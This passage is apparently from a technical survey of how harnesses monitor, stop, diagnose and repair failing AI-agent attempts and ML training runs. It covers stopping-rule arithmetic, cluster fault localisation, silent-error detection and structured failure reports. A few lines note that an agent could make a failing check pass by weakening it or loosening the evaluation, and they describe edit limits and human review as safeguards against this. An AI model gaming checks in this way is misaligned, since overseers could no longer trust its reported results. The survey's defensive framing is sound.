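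Wang and colleagues measured their savings across tasks, so some of the savings may come from giving up on hard tasks. Those savings are real if the user accepts leaving these tasks unsolved. But a harness that can recognise a hard task from its description should not start it at all.

### The value of what follows

Stopping frees a budget, and what the agent does with it can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive the effect of replacing a stopped attempt with a fresh one. Let q be the chance that the current attempt would succeed if left alone, and p the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor catches a share τ of the failing attempts and wrongly stops a share φ of the successful ones. The change in the success rate is

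G = (1 − q)·τ·p − q·φ·(1 − p)

The first term counts failures that a restart turns into successes, and the second counts successes that it turns into failures. With q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time and G = 0.5p − 0.05. Restarting then lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

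Their experiments show how easily a small sample can mislead. They ran two models on seven tasks, five times each, with a limit of 30 model calls per attempt. For GPT-5.6 Luna, restarting after 16 calls seemed to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failing attempt at one task. For a DeepSeek model, whose successes usually came later, the same rule lowered the success rate by 42.29 points. They then added 60 attempts at 12 other tasks and compared continuing with restarting at six points in each task. None of the 103 comparisons in which an attempt was still running had enough data to show which choice was better.

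Srinivasan and colleagues had far more data and found that continuing an attempt was nearly always better than restarting from scratch. They replayed recorded attempts, with each original and its replacement sharing one token limit. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 configurations, and seven of the other eight were ties. In one setting with a 75,000-token limit, continuing solved 28.7% of attempts, while restarting the half with the worst scores solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Each replacement had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again.

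Their monitor did beat random restarts in that setting, by 1.98 points, even though it couldn't tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. To explain this, they split the difference into two parts:

between tasks = Σₜ (nₜ/N) · D̄ₜ · v̄ₜ

within tasks = (1/N) · Σₜ Σᵢ (Dᵢ − D̄ₜ)(vᵢ − v̄ₜ)

Here vᵢ is the expected gain from restarting attempt i, and Dᵢ is how much more likely the monitor is to stop it than random choice would be. D̄ₜ and v̄ₜ are averages over the nₜ running attempts at task t, and N is the total number of attempts. The first part came to 1.75 points and the second to about 0.24. The monitor had mainly stopped attempts at hard tasks, which were unlikely to succeed anyway. Because beating random stops is too easy, a stopping rule should have to do better than leaving every run alone.

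Restarting works better when the new attempt can reuse the old one's work. When the monitor raises an alarm, Wang and colleagues stop the attempt and start a new one, which can inspect, apply or ignore the old attempt's code edits. With a target of 25% false stops, this raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits reached only 66.8%. Access to the edits also lowered the failure rate after false stops from 27.5% to 8.8%.

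But the method used 43.8% more tokens in total. Each additional solved task took about as many tokens as 8.4 ordinary attempts, and the average number of tokens per solved task rose by a third. Whether the extra successes are worth the extra tokens depends on V.

Interrupting an agent to correct it, without restarting, can also do harm, because a false alarm may derail an attempt that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that even perfect failure prediction, which would avoid false alarms, would raise the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an attempt midway does some harm itself.

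### From agent attempts to training jobs

The same arithmetic applies here, and the result still depends on the base rate, the share of runs that would succeed if left alone. If 70 of the 100 runs in the illustration were good instead of 30, the same monitor would break even at 25% false stops instead of 37%. An agent's recipes may improve during a search, so a threshold that produced a net saving in the first week can produce a net loss in the third.

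Calibration also matters for training runs. The rule for a single run needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 20% of the runs with p = 0.2 go on to succeed. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the runs. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the AUC for GPT-5.6 Luna's attempts was almost the same on Verified and Pro (0.622 and 0.614), but the same threshold produced 1.0% false stops on Verified and 27.8% on Pro. They suggest this is partly because attempts on Pro are longer and so are checked more times. A monitor tuned on one-hour training runs could fail in the same way on runs that last a day.

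A coding agent doesn't choose how hard its task is, but a research agent chooses its recipes, and the purpose of its search is to find out which ones are bad. A monitor that recognises a bad recipe is therefore useful. However, if its predictions rely only on settings known before launch, such as a very high learning rate, the harness could have skipped the run. To show that a monitor gets useful information from the curve, researchers should compare it with a predictor that uses only the settings.

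*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (Naik, 2026) comes closest to testing this on real training jobs. It predicts the outcomes of 23,788 short runs of small image models from their settings and early signals. Adding gradient and weight measurements to the loss and accuracy curves consistently improved the predictions, though by widely varying amounts. Naik recommends using the predictions to inform decisions about compute, but advises against letting them end runs automatically. That seems right, especially since the study deliberately sampled many runs near the boundary between success and failure, so its failure rate won't match that of an ordinary search.

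Training jobs are easier to judge early than agent attempts because they produce a number at every step, which a monitor can compare with earlier runs. Bergsma and colleagues could choose a nearly optimal setting after 10% to 30% of training. In contrast, 20,000 tokens of a coding attempt were almost no help in predicting whether it would beat another attempt at the same task.

Monitoring is also cheap relative to a training job. In the Verified test, Opus 5's checks cost about 30 cents per attempt, and the attempt itself cost about 67 cents. A 10-GPU-hour run at $6.84 per GPU-hour costs $68.40, so the same 30 cents would be less than half a percent of the run's cost. For training jobs, m is therefore close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on g and r.

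Checkpoints make the biggest difference because they let a training job resume from exactly where it stopped, whereas a coding agent can carry over only some edits. In the illustration with 40% false stops, finishing all 54 stopped runs from their checkpoints would take 378 GPU-hours and yield 12 good runs, or 31.5 GPU-hours per good run. Getting a good run from new launches would take 33.3 GPU-hours, so the harness should resume the stopped runs. With 10% false stops, finishing the 45 stopped runs would yield only three good ones at 105 GPU-hours each, so the harness should leave them stopped.

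As with a restarted agent, the saving depends on how the team uses the freed GPU time. If the GPU sits idle for the seven hours freed by stopping and the team still pays for it, stopping early saves no money.

### The runs that nobody finishes

All these calculations need the base rate r, which is hard to measure while a monitor is in use because stopped runs have no final score. The batch with 40% false stops would have 54 stopped runs. If the harness recorded them all as failures, the log would show no false stops, when there were actually 12. Only 18 of the 100 runs would have a good score, so the base rate would look like 18% instead of 30%. A new monitor trained on this log would learn to repeat the old one's errors. The agent might also drop a good idea because its only run was stopped early.

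StopLoss, AgentStop and Fail-Fast avoid this problem by letting every attempt finish, then calculating where the monitor would have stopped it and what that would have saved. Jain and Vedam count attempts that reached the limit of 30 calls only as "no success yet". They also note that their evidence has a gap, because they never took a partly finished attempt and tried both continuing it and restarting.

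A harness can approximate that experiment for a training job by resuming the random sample of stopped runs described in the previous section, using their checkpoints, whenever GPUs are free. If the agent picked the most promising runs instead, the monitor would seem worse than it is.

In the batch with 10% false stops, finishing a sample of one in ten of the 45 stopped runs would mean four or five more finished runs and about 32 extra GPU-hours, or 5% of what the batch uses. After 20 batches, the harness would have finished about 90 stopped runs, of which about six, or 7%, would have turned out good, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 14%. That whole interval is below the 21% threshold from the single-run rule, so the stops save more GPU-hours than they waste.

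## How is the cause of a failed run found?

A stopping rule can end a bad run without showing what went wrong, but a repair has to match the cause. Moving a job to new machines, for example, won't fix a bug in its code. To find the cause, an agent or engineer lists the explanations that fit the symptom, then runs tests whose results depend on which one is right.

### Seven possible causes

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
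|---|---|---|
| Code bug | the program adds the same gradient twice | the fault recurs on other machines and disappears with the previous version of the code |
| Numerical instability | values grow too large for a 16-bit number format | the gradient norm climbs before the failure, and a format with a wider range prevents it |
| Faulty data or grader | a corrupt batch, or a grader that rejects correct answers | the failure follows the same examples when their order changes, or a person disagrees with the grader |
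| Unsuitable recipe | a learning rate far too high for the model | code and data pass their checks, and changing one setting restores progress |
| Broken machine or network | a GPU that sometimes computes wrong values | one machine differs from the others, and the job runs well without it |
| Fault in the harness | a monitor that treats a live process as dead | the job's own records contradict the harness's records |
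| An idea that doesn't work | a new layer that adds nothing | the unchanged recipe reaches its usual score, the new code really runs, and repeated runs show no gain |

The causes can overlap, since a learning rate that is too high can also make values overflow. They also share symptoms. A NaN can come from a corrupt batch, a bug, an overflow or a faulty GPU, and a score that stops improving can come from almost any cause in the table. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies one month of incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs by cause. Hardware or system software caused 21 of 26 hangs, 21 of 62 illegal memory accesses (attempts to use memory the program isn't allowed to use) and 3 of 4 NaNs. The users' own code caused the rest.

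The most likely cause also depends on the size of the job. Wan and colleagues quote Meta's figure of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on about 16,000 GPUs. This figure probably counts interruptions of every kind, since it matches the total of 466 failures in 54 days (54 × 24 / 466 = 2.78) that *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes for Meta's run. *L4* studies failed jobs on a commercial training platform. On that platform, faults in particular machines, accelerators or network devices caused 42 of 100 randomly chosen failures.

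If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on eight GPUs would be interrupted about once every 237 days at Meta's rate. So when an agent has just rewritten a training script and the job fails on eight GPUs within an hour, the new code is a much more likely cause than the hardware.

Cost matters too when choosing what to test. Suppose test A costs c_A and finds the cause with probability p_A, and likewise for test B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − p_A)·c_B on average, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B)·c_A. If there is a single cause, A should therefore go first when

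p_A / c_A > p_B / c_B

A three-minute test with a 20% chance of finding the cause should go before a two-hour test with an 80% chance.

### A diagnosis from stored metrics

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes three runbooks that come with MaxText-Slurm, AMD's open-source software for launching language-model training on clusters of AMD GPUs. A runbook is a set of written instructions on which data to query, how to interpret the results and what to try next. A coding agent such as Claude Code follows one runbook to classify the failure from the log, another to search stored metrics for the cause, and a third to find slow computations. A single database holds measurements from the GPUs, the network, the host machines and the training program, each labelled with a time and machine name. The database is on disk, so the agent can still query it after a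 crash.

In one case, a job on 192 GPUs in 24 machines crashed at step 71. The user typed "triage 8043", which is the job's number, and the agent took these steps:

1. It read the log. The coordinating program had ended the job because two worker processes, tasks 8 and 10, had stopped sending heartbeats (regular signals that a process is alive). The log listed both as crashed.
2. It noticed a contradiction. Task 8 had completed step 71 normally and had then logged the notice of its own crash, which a crashed process can't do.
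3. It worked out when the heartbeats had stopped. The job ended at 19:21, and the coordinator waits 900 seconds for a heartbeat, so the last ones must have arrived at about 19:06.
4. It looked up the machines that ran the two tasks and queried their metrics for those 15 minutes. Their GPUs drew about 900 watts, as they do in active training, and their network connections had almost no errors. The machine running task 9, which the coordinator had not listed as crashed, showed the same readings.
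5. It concluded that both tasks had been training throughout and that the heartbeat system was at fault.

A separate analysis of the source code traced the fault to JAX, the library that coordinated the job, where one long-running call could block heartbeats sent over the same connection. The step times also support the agent's conclusion. Step 71 took about 30 seconds. At that pace the job would have completed about 30 steps in the 15 minutes, and every step needs every task. An agent that trusted the log would have replaced two healthy machines, and the next job could have crashed in the same way.

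Three other cases began with a loss of training speed, and each had a different cause. One job slowed from 3,293 to 2,520 tokens per second per GPU. Four of its 24 machines were resending network data, in bursts that matched the changes in speed. The user launched a new job without those four machines, and it reached 3,287 tokens per second per GPU. This confirms that the problem was among the four, but not that every one of them was faulty.

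The next job was 1% slower than an identical one, apparently because it had started from a checkpoint. The agent found about 35 runnable threads on each of the slower job's machines, compared with 18 in the faster job. It traced the extra threads to the code that restored the checkpoint, and two patches cut the gap to 0.15%.

In the last of these cases, the hardware readings were all normal. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The loss term that balances work among those sub-networks had spiked just as training slowed. The agent concluded that the model had begun to route tokens in a way that needed more communication. This diagnosis is plausible but weaker, because it rests on two changes happening together, and Huang and Gu report no rerun to test it.

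Huang and Gu present only successful diagnoses, so the agent's success rate is unknown. Several of those diagnoses needed correction along the way. They warn that the agent can fail when metrics are missing or several faults occur at once, and they want a person to confirm any high-impact action. Their agent works in a container from which it can't submit or cancel jobs, so a wrong diagnosis can't harm a run unless a person acts on it.

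### Diagnosis without a language model

Before automating diagnosis, L4 studied 428 failures of jobs that used 941 accelerators on average. Engineers took an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose each failure. Logs alone were enough in 53.9% of cases, and logs combined with other measurements were enough in another 36.0%. In the remaining 10.1%, the logs did not help.

The logs averaged 16.92 GB per failure, and searching them for the word "error" is a poor shortcut. In a sample of 100 failures, only 54.8% of the relevant log lines had the "error" label, and successful jobs print errors too. L4 uses comparisons instead:

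1. It reduces each line to a template, so that lines differing only in a number or name count as the same event.
2. It removes events that are also common in earlier successful jobs with the same settings.
3. It counts the remaining events on each machine and looks for machines with unusual counts, since all machines should be doing nearly the same work.
4. It compares the sequence of events in each training iteration with the previous ten and flags iterations that differ sharply.

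L4 found 98.2% of the relevant log events, and 78.6% of the events it flagged were relevant. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 87.3%, while existing log-analysis tools scored between 20.7% and 36.6%. For hardware faults, L4 ranked the faulty machine first in 65.8% of cases and among the top eight in 91.2%. One job on 1,024 machines failed after 20 hours and left 71 GB of recent logs. L4 picked out eight machines, and engineers found a broken accelerator in one of them. The other seven had logged errors because they communicated directly with the faulty machine.

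Step 2 suits a platform where users repeat similar jobs. An agent that rewrites the training script for every run has fewer successful runs of similar jobs to compare with, and its code may print harmless lines that L4 has not processed before.

ByteDance's ByteRobust also relies on fixed rules, but it is designed to get the job running again before anyone knows the exact cause. It checks machines and network links every few seconds and immediately replaces a machine with a fault such as a lost GPU. If the log shows a plain programming error, it restores the previous version of the code. When the cause is unclear, it stops the job and tests the GPUs and their connections. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job unchanged. If the job fails again, it restores the previous version of the code.

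Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, running the live checks and then removing machines resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting the job unchanged resolved 22.7%, and restoring earlier code resolved 9.2%. A successful restart doesn't reveal the cause, so an intermittent fault may return.

If the job still fails after all this, ByteRobust replays a smaller version of it on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, computes wrong values. The first replay uses six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. The second replay groups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups, so it is the faulty one. This method works if there is one faulty machine and the fault appears in both replays. Only 1.2% of failures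 needed it.

For hangs, ByteRobust compares stack traces, which list the functions each process is currently running. Most healthy machines show the same trace, so the system finds the machines that differ and removes the whole group they work in. In a 9,600-GPU job, this typically removes eight machines to catch one or two bad ones. Testing seven healthy eight-GPU machines for a day ties up 7 × 8 × 24 = 1,344 GPU-hours, while leaving the whole job idle for one hour wastes 9,600. Removing some healthy machines is therefore worthwhile in a large job, but the same policy would stop a job that ran on only eight machines.

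ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes to go from locating a NaN failure to restarting successfully, compared with 93 seconds for errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software. Wan and colleagues found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of the GPUs that silently corrupt data. They therefore also run one training step of a small reference model on every machine, with fixed weights and inputs, and remove any machine whose output differs by even one bit.

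A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that used ByteRobust spent up to 97% of its time training productively, though faster restarts and frequent checkpoints contributed to this along with diagnosis. Neither ByteRobust nor L4 needs a language model. But L4 can't locate a logic bug in the training framework, and ByteRobust can only revert to older code while people look for the bug. A coding agent is more useful for these bugs because it can read the source code.

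### Silent errors

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; a different Jiang from the L4 study) collected 88 silent errors, in which a job trains the model incorrectly without failing. User code and training frameworks each accounted for 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, and compilers for 8%.

A bug in the optimizer affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that Hugging Face and its partners trained on 384 GPUs. The program split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each, and those copies should have stayed identical. The bug made the program cap the gradients for these layers only on the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the team took 10 days to notice the problem. In that time the job used 384 × 24 × 10 = 92,160 GPU-hours.

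TrainCheck, the tool that the paper presents, looks for broken invariants instead of odd curves. An invariant is a rule that should hold throughout training, such as "copies of a layer have equal values on every GPU". The tool learns its rules from programs that work:

1. It runs short, trusted example programs and records their function calls and the changes to the model and optimizer.
2. It fills in rule templates from these records, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this call comes before that one".
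3. It compares the cases where a proposed rule held with those where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
4. During the real job, it checks each rule wherever the condition applies and reports any violation.

The BLOOM bug shows why the condition matters. In the example programs, parameters differed across GPUs 38 times for every time they matched, because the program had split most layers on purpose. A method that kept only frequent patterns would have discarded the rule that parameters should match. TrainCheck found that the rule holds for layers flagged as unsplit. In a reproduction of the bug, it raised an alarm at the third step, right after the program first clipped the gradients.

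TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced silent errors within one iteration. Detectors that read only the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught two. In 10 of the 18 cases, the rule that was violated identified the exact cause, and in the other eight it pointed close to it. In one of the two errors TrainCheck missed, a trainer miscalculated its number of steps and stopped early. TrainCheck missed it because it doesn't track ordinary numbers of that kind.

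Checking invariants can't reveal an unsuitable training recipe, since a program can correctly apply a bad learning rate. A research agent may also violate an invariant on purpose, for example by updating some layers only every tenth step. The agent then has to decide whether a violation is a bug or part of the experiment.

Another way to find the cause is to compare the program with a trusted reference. *TTrace* compares intermediate values and uses a mathematical bound on rounding error to identify which differences are too large. At Amazon, Wen and colleagues first found 29 of 32 silent problems by checking one part of training against a reference. They found two more by reading the code and only one through full training runs. In one comparison, some weights received eight times their correct gradient because the program had summed it across eight GPUs a second time.

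### How well agents find bugs

The Amazon agent also traces faults to their source by narrowing the search from the whole run to one machine or phase of training, then to a component, an operation and a line of code. At each level, it considers tests that could disprove its current hypothesis and picks the one that takes the fewest resources. It traced the fault to the code in 50 of 61 diagnoses.

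One explained why the DeepSeek-V4-Flash job mentioned earlier, which used eight machines, ran out of memory on long texts. The log didn't name the operation, but several GPUs had each requested hundreds of gigabytes in one piece. The agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between machines. It then found an operation in the code that allocates

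bytes = 2 × 512 × b² × L × n

for a batch of b texts of L tokens, where n is the number of stored attention entries per text. With rounding to the memory allocator's block size, this matched all 16 requests in the log exactly. The search used about half an hour on one machine. A second agent rebuilds each finding from the raw records and a human reviewer confirms it, so the results don't show how the agent would do alone.

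A benchmark gives a better idea of that. Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, planted bugs in 22 working machine-learning programs and gave them to 14 models, which could run commands and edit any file. A full repair had to restore at least 99% of the original score, keep using the parts that had contained bugs, and satisfy a language-model judge that every bug was gone. The results for Claude Opus 5.5 were:

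| Bugs per program | Full repairs | Average share of original score restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% |
| 23–60, in larger programs | 9.1% | 77.8% |

If each of ten bugs were as easy to fix as a single bug, Opus would have fixed all ten in about 0.955¹⁰ = 63% of programs. It fixed all ten in three of 22, although it restored most of the score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 restored less of the score at ten bugs but fully repaired seven programs. A recovered score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found every bug, and an agent that stops once the score recovers will often leave bugs behind.

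The most realistic bugs were the hardest to fix. Many were somewhere between a code bug and an unsuitable training recipe. They were poor choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, that lowered the score but looked reasonable in the code.

*Deep4ge* (2026) instead lets researchers measure how well a method recognises a fault from the way training unfolds. It contains 14,227 recorded training runs covering seven categories of fault. In both datasets the faults come from changes to the program, so neither tests whether an agent can tell a bug from a broken machine.

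### Faults in the harness, and ideas that fail

When the harness is at fault, an agent can waste many experiments changing the model. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* describes LinkedIn's system, which has what the paper calls a self-repairing harness. If an experiment fails because of the environment, a software dependency or the harness, the agent diagnoses the problem from the error logs and the state of the run, then writes a fix. It submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that engineers can inspect before accepting. The fix goes through the usual code review and integration tests, which check that the parts of the system still work together. The system also stores successful repairs so the agent doesn't have to diagnose the same fault again.

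Review matters more for changes to the harness than for an ordinary experiment, because a bad change can affect every later run rather than just one, including the scores that the agent compares. An agent could also make a failing check pass by weakening it. The design is sensible, but LinkedIn reports no success rate for these repairs, so its benefit is unmeasured.

Before a job uses several GPUs, the same system trains the new model for 30 steps on one GPU, which catches many code faults. This test checks that the loss falls, the gradients reach the parameters and the outputs are neither unstable nor nearly constant. It also flags an unusually low starting loss, which could mean that the answers have leaked into the inputs.

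Passing this test doesn't make the idea good. LinkedIn's agents found an improvement that held up on separate data for only 28 of 100 production models, so an agent should expect many of its ideas to fail even when the code is correct. It should still rerun the unchanged recipe in the same harness before it drops an idea. If that run also falls short of its usual score, something other than the idea is lowering the score, and the idea hasn't had a fair test.

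## What goes into a failure report, and how does it guide the code change?

A coding agent can start a repair from the raw log or from a failure report with fixed fields. Many agents still start from the log, although this works poorly.

The first problem is that an agent can read only a small part of a log as large as those in the L4 study. Karpathy instructs the agent to read the last fifty lines. That works for a program on one GPU, because Python prints the exception at the end. On a cluster, the last lines often come from processes that failed because another process failed first. Suppose one of 64 processes runs out of memory, the other 63 wait for it, and ten minutes later each prints a 30-line timeout error. The log now has 1,890 lines after the out-of-memory error that caused the failure. An agent that reads the last fifty sees only timeout errors, and might respond by making the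 timeout longer.

The cause may also be missing from the log. If a plateau rule ends a run, every line of the log looks normal, because the rule and its threshold are in the harness. Code changes since the last run that worked are often the best clue, but the log rarely shows them.

### The fields

| Field | Contents | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Run and code version | the run's number, its exact code, the run it was based on and what changed | harness |
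| Step | where the run stopped, and the last checkpoint | harness |
| Predicate | the exact condition that ended the run | harness |
| Measurements | the values that triggered it and the window they cover | harness |
| Log excerpt | the earliest unusual lines, with repeats counted instead of copied | harness |
| Suspected cause | one cause, with a probability | model |
| Ruled out | rejected causes, with the evidence against each | model |
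| Permitted scope | the files and settings that the repair may change | researcher or harness |
| Confirming test | a short experiment and its predicted result | model |

The harness should fill in the first five fields, because it already has the facts and a model might copy them wrongly. The model fills in the fields that need interpretation. The agent can use a probability to decide how much to test before it edits anything, and the harness can later check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated. The "ruled out" field keeps the next agent from repeating a test.

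The limits on what the model may edit matter because the easiest way to make a failure go away is often to loosen the stopping condition or the evaluation. The model should also write the test that will confirm the fix before it edits the code, because afterwards it can nearly always find some test that its edit passes.

### A gradient spike, from report to relaunch

This example and its numbers are invented. Each attention layer in a language model has several heads that work in parallel, and each head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one. An agent has changed the code so that each head divides its scores by its own learned number, called a temperature.

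```
INVENTED EXAMPLE
Run               147, on 8 GPUs, code version 8c1f2e
Based on          run 141 (the incumbent)
Changed           attention.py: a learned temperature for each head
Stopped at        step 2,313 (last checkpoint: step 2,000)
Predicate         gradient norm above 10 x its median over the
                  200 steps before the rise, 3 steps in a row
Measurements      median norm, steps 2,111-2,310: 0.8
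                  norm, steps 2,311-2,313: 9.6, 31, 118
                  loss, steps 2,310-2,313: 3.12, 3.14, 3.90, 6.41
                  lowest temperature, steps 2,000, 2,200, 2,300:
                  0.31, 0.17, 0.04
Log excerpt       "step 2311 loss 3.14 grad_norm 9.6"
                  (no earlier errors or warnings)
Suspected cause   code bug: nothing keeps a temperature away from
                  zero (probability 0.8)
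Ruled out         bad batch: run 141 had no spike on the same data
                  bad GPU: all 8 agree on a fixed test step
Not ruled out     learning rate too high for the temperatures
Permitted scope   the temperature calculation in attention.py;
                  not the data, learning rate, evaluation or predicate
Confirming test   replay steps 2,000-2,400 on the same batches:
                  old code spikes again, new code stays below 8
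```

The temperature had been falling for 300 steps before the norm jumped, so it is more likely to be the cause of the spike than a result. The mathematics fits too. The gradient for a temperature T contains the factor 1/T², which grows about 60-fold when T falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The agent changes one line:

```
- scores = scores / temperature
+ scores = scores / temperature.clamp(min=0.1)
```

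The new code treats any temperature below 0.1 as 0.1. The agent then checks the edit in three stages:

1. Without a GPU, it sets a temperature to 0.001 and confirms that the output contains no NaN or infinity.
2. It loads the checkpoint from step 2,000 and computes the loss on one batch with both versions. The lowest temperature there is 0.31, so the two losses should be identical. If they differ, the edit has changed something else.
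3. It replays 400 steps with each version. At 0.9 seconds a step, the two replays take 12 minutes, or 1.6 GPU-hours.

The old code spikes again near step 2,311, and the new code's norm never exceeds 1.1. The harness saves the new code's state at step 2,400 and relaunches the job from there as run 148, with the same predicate.

If the old code had not spiked again, the failure might have been a temporary hardware fault, and a clean replay of the new code would not have shown that the edit worked. If both versions had spiked, the agent should have undone the edit, moved this cause to "ruled out" and tested the learning rate.

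The repair has a side effect that the next report should cover. A temperature that falls below 0.1 no longer receives a gradient, so it may stay there. Run 148 should log how many heads are stuck. It also has to beat run 141, because the test showed only that the spike is gone, and learned temperatures may be a poor idea even when they work correctly.

### Eureka and AIDE

Since at least 2023, researchers have fed training measurements back to models that rewrite code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. A reward function is the code that scores a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by adding up several components. For a hand that turns an object, the components might reward rotating the object towards the goal and keeping the fingertips close to it.

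Eureka had GPT-4 write 16 versions of the reward function, trained a robot with each, and selected the best. It then sent GPT-4 a "reward reflection", a text listing the value of every reward component and the task score at several points in training. The task score alone shows that one function is worse than another but not why. If the rotation reward stays flat while the distance reward rises, the robot has learned to hold the object without turning it, and the rotation component needs to be changed. The prompt also explained when to rescale, rewrite or discard a component. In one sequence of edits, GPT-4 changed a constant from 20 to 30, replaced the raw distance with a capped exponential, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

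Eureka repeated this for five rounds of 16 candidates and ran the whole search five times, for a total of 400 reward functions per task. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But the reflection contained only measurements, with no suspected cause and no test to confirm one. Eureka could work without a diagnosis because its simulator was fast enough to train every candidate in every round.

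*AIDE* (2025) applied a similar loop to whole machine-learning programs. It stores every program in a tree, where each branch is an attempt to improve on the program above. A model drafts a new program, debugs one that crashed or improves one that works. In the version that *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) analyses, the agent first writes five drafts, then chooses at random between debugging and improving. The failure report is the crashed program with its error output. Few other attempts benefit from it because, according to *SpecBench* (2026), an AIDE agent sees the path from the root of the tree to the best program so far, but none of the programs on neighbouring branches.

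AIDE's successor came from an automated search over the agent's code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from a simplified AIDE and let another agent propose 99 rewrites over eight days. They accepted seven, which raised the agent's benchmark grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

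The final agent still drafts, debugs and improves programs, but it handles failures differently. The starting version put the full history of attempts and their output into every drafting and improvement prompt. The final version uses a short summary instead, which made prompts about 7 to 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. When at least 15% of its programs have bugs, it also includes as many as three recurring error messages so that new programs can avoid those errors. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes produced the gains. The memory keeps only the final error line of each failure, which in the 64-process example would be a timeout.

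### Who decides, who advises and who edits

Several systems from 2026 separate deciding whether something is wrong from advising what to do about it. The reason, according to Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, is that asking a model to diagnose and fix a problem encourages it to find one, and its advice can then derail an attempt that was going well. In one case, an agent followed an advisor's plan to edit a file that did not exist and failed a task it had solved without help.

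The LivePlan system monitors agents that fix software issues. Ordinary code checks each step for ten patterns, such as repeating an action or submitting a fix without testing it. The system calls a model only when a pattern appears, and gives it the task, the previous advice, the steps taken since then, and a standard message for the pattern. The model recommends only the next step. For serious patterns, such as submitting without a test, the system also blocks the action. CoMind sets a similar limit for training runs by banning fixes from its monitor.

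*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a component called AgentMonitor to track agents as they reproduce and improve published models. AgentMonitor uses the stream of commands and output to identify the agent's current phase, such as installing software, launching an experiment or evaluating it. This helps it distinguish ten failed installations of the same package, with no change of phase, from ten productive steps. It sends general directions, such as to abandon the automatic installer and build the environment by hand, and leaves the code to the working agent. A separate component, AgentFix, makes the repairs. It may fix paths, packages and missing scripts, but may not change the data split or how the evaluation works.

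A failure report can also sort the failure into a fixed category, with a set response to each. ADP-MA, which Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, built for data pipelines, uses four:

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Code | a missing import | retry with a local fix |
| Meaning | a missing filter | test on 10, 100 and 1,000 rows before the full data; check the expected columns |
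| Data quality | rows silently vanish | fixed rules raise a warning or stop the job |
| Plan | one step for a job that needs several | revise the plan |

The failure categories keep an agent from rewriting its plan over a typo, or from patching code when the plan itself can't work. They apply fairly well to training jobs, which would also need categories for hardware failures and for ideas that fail.

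Comparing several failure reports can reveal more than reading each one alone. *ECDYSIS* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) improves the harness around an agent by collecting all the agent's failures in a round before changing anything. Each record contains the task, the reason the attempt ended, the tool calls and the surrounding context. The system groups similar failures and prioritizes groups that cover at least two tasks. Three model roles (analyst, critic and engineer) then discuss the groups, and a fourth writes a specification of the changes. A coding agent makes one set of edits per round, and the system keeps them only if the overall training score improves.

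For training jobs, the same comparison helps to locate the fault. If one recipe produces NaNs and five others don't, that recipe is the most likely cause. If six unrelated recipes fail in the same way, the fault is probably in something they share. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, report a case of a shared fault from twelve weeks of running research agents at Amazon. On a book recommendation system whose training runs took 6 to 52 minutes on a single GPU, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluation code could not process a larger batch within its 600-second limit. The failures continued until a person stepped in. A harness that paused after two identical failures would have prevented the other nine.

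### Does a structured report lead to better repairs?

The clearest test of specific advice is in software repair. Liu and colleagues compared their full system with versions that lacked one part, on a set of hard Python issues:

| Agent's model | No help | Standard messages only | Advice every five steps | Advice when a rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
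| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The agent solved 4 to 9 percentage points more issues with advice written for the situation than with standard messages triggered by the same rules. Giving advice only when a rule fired added 2 to 5 points over giving it on a fixed schedule. The advisor was a stronger model than the agent, so part of the gain may come from its ability rather than the form of the feedback.

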